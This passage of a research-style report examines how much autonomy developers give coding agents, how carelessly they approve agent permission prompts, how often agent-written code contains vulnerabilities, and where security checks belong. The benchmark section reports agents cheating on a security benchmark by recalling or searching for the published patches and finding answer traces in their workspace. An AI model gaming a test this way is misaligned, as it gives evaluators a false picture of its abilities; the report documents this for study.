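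Developers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to test the result and ship it without reading anything.

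About three quarters of respondents still looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees were less careful because the agent was in a sandbox, which is reasonable for commands whose effects stay inside it. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The true rates of skimming are probably higher than reported, since few people like to admit carelessness.

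People tired of prompts may also grant an agent far wider access than it needs, which Osmani calls "permission laundering." The log then contains fewer prompts, and a team that counts only prompts might conclude that its agents are behaving better.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked the same developers about permission prompts and code review, which makes it possible to check whether those who skim the prompts make up for it when they review the code. They recruited users of coding agents in August and September through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 for faults such as incomplete answers, duplicates and failed attention checks, and another 251 for finishing in under 13 minutes. They removed seven more after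 reading suspicious responses by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The final sample was 203 developers.

Just over half of them, 105, carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. The share for any single type was much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. None of the seven types is trivial, and they include destructive commands and changes to production settings.

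Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by watching their actions more closely. Higher autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action, and with greater use of safeguards in none. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear more stories and click through more prompts. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to often approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

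These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, most of them in the United States, so 61% is not an estimate for the profession. The strict screening may also have discarded some honest respondents who read quickly. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels, which makes it less likely that the screening produced them. A harder problem is that respondents may have meant different things by approval. Wu and colleagues did not ask about standing rules that pre-approve commands, and 79% of the sample used Claude Code, whose default changed during the survey period. Some respondents may have been describing prompts they clicked through, and others prompts they no longer saw. Only 41 of the 203 respondents logged or audited agent actions, so few could have checked their answers.

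### Why one level rarely fits a whole team

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in each of 11 activities. Developers most often reported high autonomy for testing (53%), and least often for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Knowing who was using an agent would therefore help far more in guessing its autonomy than knowing what it was working on. The remaining 70% is partly noise, but may also include each developer's own ideas about which work is risky, so the result doesn't mean that developers ignore the task.

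When a team assigns autonomy levels to different kinds of change, people's habits may override them. Wu and colleagues suspect that the tools contribute, because many agents set permissions for a whole session or project and offer no easy way to set stricter permissions for login code than for help pages.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, found a similar pattern in what developers would accept, rather than what they practise. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models assigned each of 1,535 responses to one of five levels under fixed rules, and two researchers checked a sample. The median response let AI do the work but required the developer's sign-off before it took effect. In 26% of responses, the developer would accept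 more autonomy than that, including 16% that would accept full automation. The type of task, developers' attitudes to it and their measured traits together accounted for 7% of the variation. Adding each person's general leaning raised that to 49%.

Developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Developers accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with, and more for work on quality and risk than for ordinary development. This last finding seems to conflict with the low rating for security in Wu and colleagues' survey, probably because Choudhuri and colleagues' category combines security with testing, which developers are happy to hand over. The Microsoft developers still insisted on giving approval themselves for security assessment before merge.

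The developers in Choudhuri and colleagues' study may have answered earlier than its publication date suggests. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers, and Choudhuri and colleagues also had 860 responses before they excluded people whose written answers had too little detail to classify. If both papers used the same survey, these developers answered more than a year before those in Wu and colleagues' study, and their limits may have changed since.

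Asking developers to name their level is a poor substitute for measuring it. Wu and colleagues first offered Feng and colleagues' five roles as survey answers, but participants in a small pilot found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. The roles can still help a team write its definition, but asking "Did you read the last change you approved?" will get more reliable answers than asking "Are you a consultant or an approver?"

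### The share of changes that somebody examined

Pull request records show who approved a change, but the approved fraction is only an upper limit on the fraction actually reviewed. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. A team therefore also needs some evidence that the approver read the code.

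Review time is the easiest sign to collect, and Osmani recommends tracking it for each accepted change. It is better for showing that a reviewer didn't read a change than for confirming that they did. Nobody examines 400 lines in 40 seconds, but a page can stay open for an hour while the reviewer is away. Comments about particular lines are stronger evidence of reading, though a careful reviewer who finds no problems may leave none. In doubtful cases, a colleague can ask the reviewer within a day or two what the change did and what they looked at.

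### Measuring one week

A team can combine the three kinds of evidence as follows:

1. Turn the declared level into statements that a record could contradict, such as "a person approves every package installation".
2. Collect the settings in force on each developer's machine, including personal rules, the usual mode and the sandbox. The shared template is not enough.
3. Take the logs of an ordinary week that has already ended, so that nobody's behaviour changes because of the measurement. Count how many actions ran without a person answering a prompt. Approval by a standing rule, a classifier, a hook or another agent counts as automatic.
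4. List the agent changes merged that week and decide which ones a person examined closely, asking the reviewers where the record is unclear.
5. Break the results down by developer and by kind of change before taking any average.
6. Repeat the exercise when the model, the harness or its defaults change.

The log counts need only the permission decisions, not the text of developers' requests, which Codex leaves out of its logs by default.

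Suppose another team at the invoice company, with six developers, calls its agents "supervised". By this it means that a developer approves anything consequential and reads every change before merge. One week's invented records give these results:

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved automatically | 3,560 of the 4,000 that ran | 89% |
| Prompts that a developer accepted | 440 of 454 | 97% |
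| Turns that a developer interrupted | 30 of 500 | 6% |
| Merged changes with a human approval | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Merged changes that a person examined closely | 18 of 60 | 30% |

Of the 4,000 actions, 1,400 edited files, installed packages or used the network, and 1,000 of these (71%) ran without a prompt, so the automatic share does not consist only of file reads, which could be harmless. The share also varied by developer. Two developers worked in bypass mode, and all 2,900 of their actions were automatic. For the other four, 660 of 1,100 actions (60%) were automatic. The interruption rate is ordinary by Anthropic's figures and would not have alerted anyone.

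CI merged 15 of the 60 changes with no human approval. Reviewers approved 20 of the other 45 within a minute of opening them, although each was over 200 lines long. For another seven, the reviewers said they had read only the agent's summary and the test results. That leaves 18 reviewed changes, or 30% of the 60. If the reviewers had read the code for all 20 quick approvals elsewhere first, the total would rise to 38, or 63%. The team should report a range of 30% to 63% until it has asked them. Even the higher figure is far from "every change". The 18 changes were also mostly small and contained 1,100 of the week's 9,200 changed lines, or 12%.

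"Supervised" corresponds to Level 1 on Osmani's scale, where the agent asks before doing anything consequential. This team's agents took 71% of consequential actions without asking, which puts the team at Level 2 or above. On Shapiro's ladder, a team that reads all its agents' code belongs at Level 3 at most, but even on the generous count, there were at least 22 changes that nobody examined, and those belong at Level 4 or higher. Five of the week's changes touched login or access control, and a person had closely examined two of them.

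## Estimating the vulnerabilities in agent-written code

The six-developer team at the invoice company merged 60 agent changes in a week, and people closely examined between 18 and 38 of them. The risk from the rest depends on how often agents' changes contain vulnerabilities, and published figures vary widely. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found security flaws in 79% of one agent's working solutions. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 live applications it audited. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious code in only 2.9% of agents' pull requests, a lower share than in people's pull requests.

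All three figures can be right, because they measure different things in different kinds of code. None is the invoice company's rate, but together they help show what rate is plausible.

### Tasks with a known trap

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called SusVibes to test "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want and barely reviews the code. Each task starts from a commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project. The researchers took the version before the fix and had an agent remove the feature that contained the vulnerability. Another agent wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested must then build the feature in the project's existing codebase. These codebases average 236,000 lines.

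Two sets of tests grade the result. The first checks whether the feature works, and the second checks for the known flaw. Zhao and colleagues accepted a task only if the flawed version passed the first set and failed the second, and the repaired version passed both. They also rewrote security tests that would have rejected different but equally safe solutions.

One task is to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returns immediately when there is no usable password, so an attacker can work out which usernames exist by measuring response times. The function still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, so ordinary tests pass.

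With the SWE-agent harness, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57.0% of the 186 tasks, but only 11.8% of all tasks securely. Across all 12 model-harness combinations, the share of tasks solved securely ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Some sources give slightly different figures because the first version of the benchmark, from December 2025, had 200 tasks. Endor Labs, a security company, reports that version's best result as 61% working and 10.5% secure.

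Security hints helped only a little. The standard prompt already contained a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, it solved 15.1% of tasks securely. When the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list, it solved 14.5% securely, but the share of tasks with working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. The agent chose about seven types per task, although the average task had only one, and it still often missed the right one.

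Newer models do much better. In September 2026, Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code for its public leaderboard, which extends SusVibes. The agent solved 87.2% of tasks and solved 37.4% securely, so 57% of the working solutions still had a security flaw.

Some of the improvement may come from agents recalling or finding existing patches, which are public because the tasks come from public projects. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, describes agents that found traces of the answer in their workspace or recalled the published patch. The company confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Fable 5.1, down from 40 by Fable 5.0. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, noticed agents searching online for the original patches and had to block them from doing so.

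The newer *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers more languages and produces similar results. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild part of the repository. Hidden tests then attack the running program. Six recent models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Memory may have lowered Fable 5's score, since it often reproduced the original project's code with the vulnerability still in it. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar range for four models, 24% to 36%, from a study funded by the security company Checkmarx.

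In this benchmark, adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three models tested gained more than 15 points. Hints had a weak effect in SusVibes, but its agents had a security reminder from the start, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding more detail. The SusVibes models were also about a year older.

These benchmarks measure how often an agent falls into a trap, given that there is one. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human developer once got wrong, so the original developers would score zero on it. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents are worse than people, or how often they make mistakes in ordinary work. To get a rate for all changes, a team would have to multiply the benchmark's failure rate by the share of its changes that contain such a trap:

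*share of changes with a flaw = share with a trap × share of traps the agent falls into*

If one change in 20 has a trap and the agent falls into 57% of them, about 3% of changes will have a flaw. If one in five has a trap, about 11% will. The share of changes with a trap depends on the team's own software.

### An audit of live applications

Deng and colleagues studied finished software instead. They searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Claude Code and the app-building platform Lovable, and found 74,800 repositories. Filtering by size, documentation and activity left 38,078. They kept only projects whose first commit came from an AI and in which AI wrote at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of the 9,041 remaining projects, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The researchers randomly selected 200 of these.

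Four automated auditors, made by pairing two coding agents with two sets of security instructions, examined each application and produced 11,150 raw reports. After the researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, 2,125 candidates were left. Another agent traced whether an attacker's input could reach each candidate and tried a harmless probe on the live application, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two researchers then reviewed every remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable, found in 182 applications.

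To see what this process missed, two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing its results. They found nothing new, which with a sample of 20 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 15%, so the count is fairly reliable. Nearly two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The largest category was broken access control, with 339 vulnerabilities. The invoice service's missing permission check belongs to that category.

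The sample is much less representative of professional work. The 90% rule selects projects in which people wrote, and probably repaired, almost none of the code. Half the projects in the larger collection went from first to last commit in under nine days. Deng and colleagues present their figures alongside OWASP's statistics for applications in general, but warn that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The audit therefore cannot show that people would have done better. They also found that stronger prompts and harnesses reduced the vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them.

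The 91% also depends heavily on application size. Applications of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities and those over 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, although the smaller ones had about four times as many per 1,000 lines. At these densities, few applications of any length would have no vulnerabilities.

### Pull requests with a human baseline

Kraishan compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories that also received agent pull requests. The security comparison covers only 8,933 of the 37,623 pull requests because it is limited to changes in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

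A program searched the added lines for text patterns associated with eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. Kraishan calls a match a "smell", because it may be harmless. The program found at least one smell in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. The odds of a smell (the number of pull requests with one divided by the number without) were 37% lower for agents. This is an odds ratio of 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.85, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

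Much of the difference came from passwords and keys in the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Among the agents, Cursor's rate was 1.6% and Claude Code's was 9.5%, but Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for every other group. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

Pattern matching can flag harmless code and miss real vulnerabilities. An early version of the path traversal pattern matched ordinary import statements and inflated that count about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. None of the eight patterns covers missing authorization, so a change that exposed every customer's invoices could count as clean. People also chose which tasks to give to agents, and may have picked the simpler ones. Only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from the 810 repositories in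 the human sample, so some of the gap may reflect differences between projects.

In contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), another study of pull requests from the same collection, found that agents' merged changes needed repair more often than people's. Later changes repaired 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's within 30 days. People labelled a sample of the possible repairs, and a language model, checked against those labels, classified the rest. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an interval of 1.10 to 2.39. These repairs cover bugs of every kind, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were about as prone to defects as people's, or less so, though most of the differences were not significant.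 Whether agents did better or worse than people in this period therefore depends on what a study counts.

### Why the rates are so far apart

| Source | Code examined | What counts as a flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Features that a person once wrote insecurely | Failing a test for the known flaw | 79% of working solutions |
| Deng and colleagues | Whole web applications, at least 90% AI-written | A vulnerability that two reviewers judged exploitable | 91% of applications |
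| Kraishan | Single pull requests in popular projects | A match with a text pattern | 2.9% of agent pull requests |

Much of the gap between the last two rows comes from the difference in size between applications and pull requests. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, and the pull requests in Kraishan's security comparison added about 151 lines each on average. At that density, a change of this size would contain an average of 0.06 vulnerabilities, or one for every 16 changes. At least 94% of such changes would therefore be clean, even though 91% of the applications were vulnerable. The remaining difference, between 6% and 2.9%, is modest considering that one study confirmed exploitable flaws of every type and the other matched eight patterns. The conversion is rough because flaws are not spread evenly over the lines of a program.

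The rate of vulnerabilities also depends on the existing code. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same kinds of task alongside secure and insecure code. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap between the two conditions was 35.4%. In 96 tasks to add a new web backend to a repository, insecure surrounding code reduced the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% on average. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project, and they recognized the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9%. Two companies using the same agent with the same settings can therefore have quite different vulnerability rates.

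Some widely quoted figures are also old. Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, but Copilot was then an autocomplete tool. Veracode, which sells code-security testing, reported in 2025 that models passed 55% of its security tests. A year later, the average for more than 100 models was 56% (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). An average over so many models is a poor guide to the few that a team might use. GPT-5.5, the best model in Veracode's summer results, passed 68% (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). By the end of October, Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, describes progress as slow.

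### Does more autonomy mean more flaws?

At a higher autonomy level, the agent might write more flaws, or people might catch fewer even if the agent's code stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 changes contain a flaw and that reviewers notice half the flaws in the changes they read. If people review every change, 2.5 flaws per 100 changes get through. If they review 30% of changes, 4.25 get through. A study that counts flaws in merged code can therefore find a large effect of autonomy when the only difference is the amount of review.

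The most direct comparison of ways of working comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to share their logs, and ran the static analyzer Semgrep on the code before and after each commit. Per 1,000 added lines, new alerts appeared at these rates:

- **0.12** when people wrote all the committed code;
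- **0.15** when people and the agent both wrote some of it;
- **0.47** when the agent wrote at least 99%.

The last rate is almost four times the first, but the difference is hard to attribute to autonomy. The groups differ in who wrote the code, not necessarily in how closely anyone supervised it, and developers interrupted or corrected the agent about as often in the third group as in the second. People also weren't randomly assigned to groups, so beginners, throwaway projects and web applications could all be more common in the third.

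Commit size may also distort the comparison. The rate for all commits is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools the same three groups, the agent-written commits supplied at most about 6% of the added lines, although they came from 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been much larger, and a few huge additions of routine code would lower their rate per line.

Using an agent for some of the work does not seem to be enough to cause the increase, since the rate for shared work is so close to the rate for human-only work. The increase comes from something about the sessions in which people wrote no code, which could be the missing human contribution, the type of project or the type of user.

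Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, come closer to isolating the effect of changing tools. They followed open-source projects month by month before and after the first pull request from an agent, and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted one. This controls for the fact that some projects always had worse code. The most relevant are the 117 projects that had already used AI assistants inside their code editors, because they moved to a more autonomous tool. Their static-analysis warnings rose by 19%, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The complexity of their code rose more clearly, by 43%. Both measures reflect general code quality and do not count exploitable flaws. Some of the differences appeared before the projects adopted agents, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

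*The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) reports 10% more vulnerabilities with an AI assistant and 22% more in a simulation of vibe coding, compared with traditional programming. It describes the traditional baseline only as "minimal", so even the larger increase could amount to very few flaws.

Giving an agent a larger task does not seem to make its code less secure. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the six models' rates of working, secure code stayed about the same or rose when they rebuilt part of a repository instead of filling in a function. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the agent to repeat the original mistake, whereas an agent that designs a whole module chooses its own checks. No person took part in these runs, so they test the effect of the task's breadth, not the developer's involvement.

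Results on the same benchmark give reason to expect autonomy to matter more for some weaknesses than others. Models avoided memory errors most often, in 34.3% of attempts, compared with 18.3% for access control errors and 0.7% for information exposure. A routine check in the code itself prevents memory errors, whereas preventing the other two weaknesses requires a rule about who may see what, which the request never stated. With no developer in the session to supply that rule, agents would probably leave out more permission checks but make few additional memory errors. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

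To test properly how autonomy affects the number of flaws in agent-written code, researchers would give developers the same model and tasks, randomly assign the developers to different levels of involvement, and have auditors examine the code without knowing which level produced it. Until somebody does this, teams have good reason to assume that more autonomy lets more flaws through when it reduces review, but they have no reliable figure for how many more flaws the agent will write.

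### Making an estimate for one team

A team can measure its own vulnerability rate by auditing a random sample of its merged changes. The result already reflects the team's codebase, tasks and review.

1. **Decide what to count.** A workable definition is "a merged agent change that introduced a vulnerability an attacker could exploit". Count the change as flawed even if somebody has since repaired it, and count a change with two flaws once.
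2. **List every agent change merged in a fixed period, then sample at random.** Put changes to sensitive areas, such as login and access control, in a separate group and sample more of them, or the audit may include only a handful.
3. **Audit each one for an hour or so, with the surrounding code open.** Use scanners and an AI auditor to suggest problems, and have a person with security knowledge confirm them, ideally by exploiting them on a private copy of the service. The auditor should not have written or approved the change. Confirmation matters: of the 2,125 distinct candidates that Deng and colleagues started from, only 56% survived.
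4. **Record the details of each flaw.** These include the CWE entry, the severity, the size of the change, the agent's mode and whether a person had examined the code. If most of the flaws are missing permission checks, a better path traversal scanner will not help much.
5. **Calculate the rate and an interval for each group, then weight the groups by their true sizes.**

Suppose the six-developer team merges 720 agent changes in 12 weeks, 60 of them in sensitive areas. The results are invented, and their 95% intervals are calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when flaws are rare.

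| Group | Merged | Audited | Flawed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and access control | 60 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Everything else | 660 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 1% to 8% |
| All changes, weighted | 720 | 140 | 9 | 4% | 2% to 9% |

The team deliberately audited a disproportionate number of sensitive changes, so it should weight the results rather than divide 9 by 140, which would give 6.4%. With the right weights, the best estimate is 29 flawed changes among the 720, and anything from about 15 to 66 is plausible. That range is wide, but much more useful than a choice between 2.9% and 91%. If the audit had found no flaws in the 100 ordinary changes, the team still could not have concluded that their flaw rate was zero. A rule of thumb for such cases sets the upper limit at three divided by the sample size, which is 3% here.

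The interval accounts for sampling error but not for flaws the auditors missed. To estimate those, a colleague can plant known vulnerabilities in copies of some changes and mix the copies into the audit. If the auditors find eight out of ten, the team should divide its measured rate by 0.8, so a rate of 4% becomes 5%. Ten planted flaws give only a rough correction. They should include some missing checks as well as errors that scanners find easily.

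The estimate will also go out of date. The best secure score on SusVibes rose from about 13% to 37% in less than a year, so the team needs a new sample whenever it changes its model or how much of the code people read.

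## Deciding where the first security check belongs

By its audit's estimate, the six-developer team merges about 29 flawed changes every 12 weeks. It could look for the flaws at any of the five checking points, and the common advice in 2026 is to start inside the agent's own session. A security check that runs before the agent hands over its work is called an early check, whether it scans each edit or the finished change. The argument for early checks has three premises:

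1. Agents produce more code than people can review.
2. Later code builds on an early flaw, so the flaw spreads.
3. An agent repairs a flaw best while it still has the request, the plan and the code in its context.

Most of the people who argue for early security checks sell tools that perform them. Snyk's *Is prevention essentially a solved problem?* (2026) makes the fullest argument, and Snyk's products include a scanner that runs as an agent writes files. Underhill (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Evolution of Code Security in Modern Development*, interviews Jeremy Katz of Sonar, which makes code analysis tools. Katz argues that agents stick rigidly to their first assumptions, so errors compound unless something catches them early. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Need Built-In Security for Agentic Development Era*, reports a talk by Boaz Barzel of Ox Security, another vendor, who told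 the audience, "We have to shift into the agent." AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends checks both in the editor and before merge, and uses Amazon's own coding tool, Kiro, as its example.

Anderson (2026) has less to gain than the vendors, since GEICO, the insurer that published *The Agentic SDLC*, uses such tools. Anderson would enforce security mainly through checks inside the agent's session and keep merge gates (checks that a change must pass before it can merge) as an audit and a safety net. The vendors may still be right, but their premises need testing separately because each premise supports a different conclusion about timing.

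### More code than people can read

The best evidence for the first premise comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, people approved about half without a written comment. They may still have read the code, so the share that people examined closely could be well above 21%, but it almost certainly fell.

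The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories. Another 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and the remaining 16% had a recorded human review. Maintainers can also read a change without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests without review fell steadily over the months it covered, so by that measure people in those projects were catching up.

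It is also unclear how much harm the missing reviews do. In He and colleagues' data, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports the opposite trend. In its data on 22,000 developers, 31% more pull requests merged without review and incidents per pull request more than tripled. The two sources count different things, and an undiscovered vulnerability would not show up in either.

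Anderson cites a survey in which developers dismissed 65% of the issues that AI tools raised during code review, and concludes that review has stopped working as a security control. But Anderson also cites a test of static analyzers in which only 35.7% of alerts were correct. If the AI tools were about as accurate, careful developers would have dismissed roughly 64% of the issues. The dismissal rate alone is therefore not evidence that the developers were careless.

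The first premise is sound for companies that push hard for volume. However, it only supports running automatic checks and doesn't show when they should run. A scanner in CI keeps up with 200 changes a week as easily as a scanner in the agent's session. The company that He and colleagues studied closed most of its gap this way, raising the share of pull requests with an automated review from about 19% to 84%.

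### Flaws that spread

Vechev's experiments directly support the second premise, finding that agents copy flaws from similar code elsewhere in a project. In the C and C++ tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. Across five models, the gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points.

In the tests with new web backends, secure applications in neighbouring folders raised the share of correct and secure results by 4.4 points on average, slightly more than insecure ones lowered it. Instructions only partly controlled the influence of neighbouring code. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached with no neighbours, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbours also helped less with this warning than with an instruction to follow their style.

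The best time for the first security check depends on which code the next agent will read. If two agents start separate tasks from the main branch, neither sees the other's unmerged work, so a merge gate stops a flaw from spreading between their changes as well as an early check does. An early check has an advantage when a flaw can spread before merge, as when one long task produces many files or a second agent builds on the first one's unfinished branch. Vechev's experiments did not test whether an agent copies its own earlier mistakes, though it would be surprising if agents were more critical of their own code than of other people's.

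Anderson cites a 2025 study of repeated work by one agent, in which critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five rounds of revision without security checks. Anderson infers that a gate at the end would be checking code that had already deteriorated. That is true, but the gate would still examine the final version, including the flaws from all five rounds. The study gives a reason to check long tasks along the way and to expect more alerts at the end, but it doesn't suggest that the final scan would miss flaws an earlier one would catch.

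Flaws can also spread from code that is already in the repository. If the invoice service has an old download page that never checks who owns a file, an agent may copy the pattern into every new page. Fixing the old page could then prevent more flaws than any check on new changes.

### Context and the cost of a late repair

Facebook's experience with Infer, its static analyzer, is classic evidence that the timing of a check affects whether developers fix what it finds. Infer first ran overnight on the whole Android codebase, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to developers, who fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alerts were the same. Developers explained that an overnight report made them stop working on one problem to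 recall another, and that it might concern code they had never worked on.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the overnight run reported problems in old code already in use, while the later comments concerned new code that its author was still working on. It also supports moving checks to code review, before merge, but not necessarily to the time when the code is being written. The difficulty with old alerts was that people resented the interruption, which an agent does not.

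In Snyk's version of the premise, an agent that still has the request and specification can confirm that a repair is secure and that the feature still does what the developer asked for. Later, somebody has to re-establish that with tests. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the same underlying model, using tasks on which all three had written working but insecure code. After seeing the failing security tests, the agents repaired 85.7% of the flaws. The study did not test whether a fresh session could make the same repairs, so it cannot show how much the context helped.

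The paper did test whether the repair improved later work. On a variant of the same task, agents that had never encountered the flaw introduced it in 36.7% of attempts. The rate was 13.9% for agents that continued in the session containing the repair and 35.6% for agents in a new session. Keeping the session open did not help on different tasks with the same type of weakness. An early repair is therefore most useful when an agent is about to write several similar pieces of code, such as upload handlers for invoices, receipts and contracts.

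Context can be kept without keeping the session open. Guo and colleagues asked agents to write down what they had learned, and on variants of the task the notes worked as well as the open session. A team can also store the request and the plan with the pull request, so that whoever repairs the code later, person or agent, knows what it was meant to do. This makes the third premise much weaker, but only for teams that do it.

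A related claim is that a flaw takes far more effort to fix the later somebody finds it, often a hundred times more. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this claim to a 1981 textbook and its related works. The textbook used data from large systems of the 1970s. They tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the time they spent on each kind of work.

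| Stage at which the team fixed the fault | Fault made while coding | Fault in the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Unit test | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Integration test | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| System test | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |

These median times include finding the fault, fixing it and checking the repair. The differences within each column were not statistically significant. Only one combination of stages in the study showed a significant rise, a threefold increase for planning faults that survived until unit testing. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only intermittently, in certain kinds of project.

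All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, whose frequent early reviews may have removed the most troublesome faults before they became time-consuming to fix. The projects were mostly small, and the data stop before release, so they don't measure the cost of a leaked invoice. But they undermine the claim that a coding fault becomes dramatically harder to fix between writing and merge. The evidence is less clear for requirements faults. Their median fix time roughly doubled by system test, and the slowest tenth took over two hours, compared with 42 minutes at requirements review. The missing permission check is closer to a requirements fault than a coding fault, so if late discovery adds much fix time anywhere before release, it probably does so for faults like this one.

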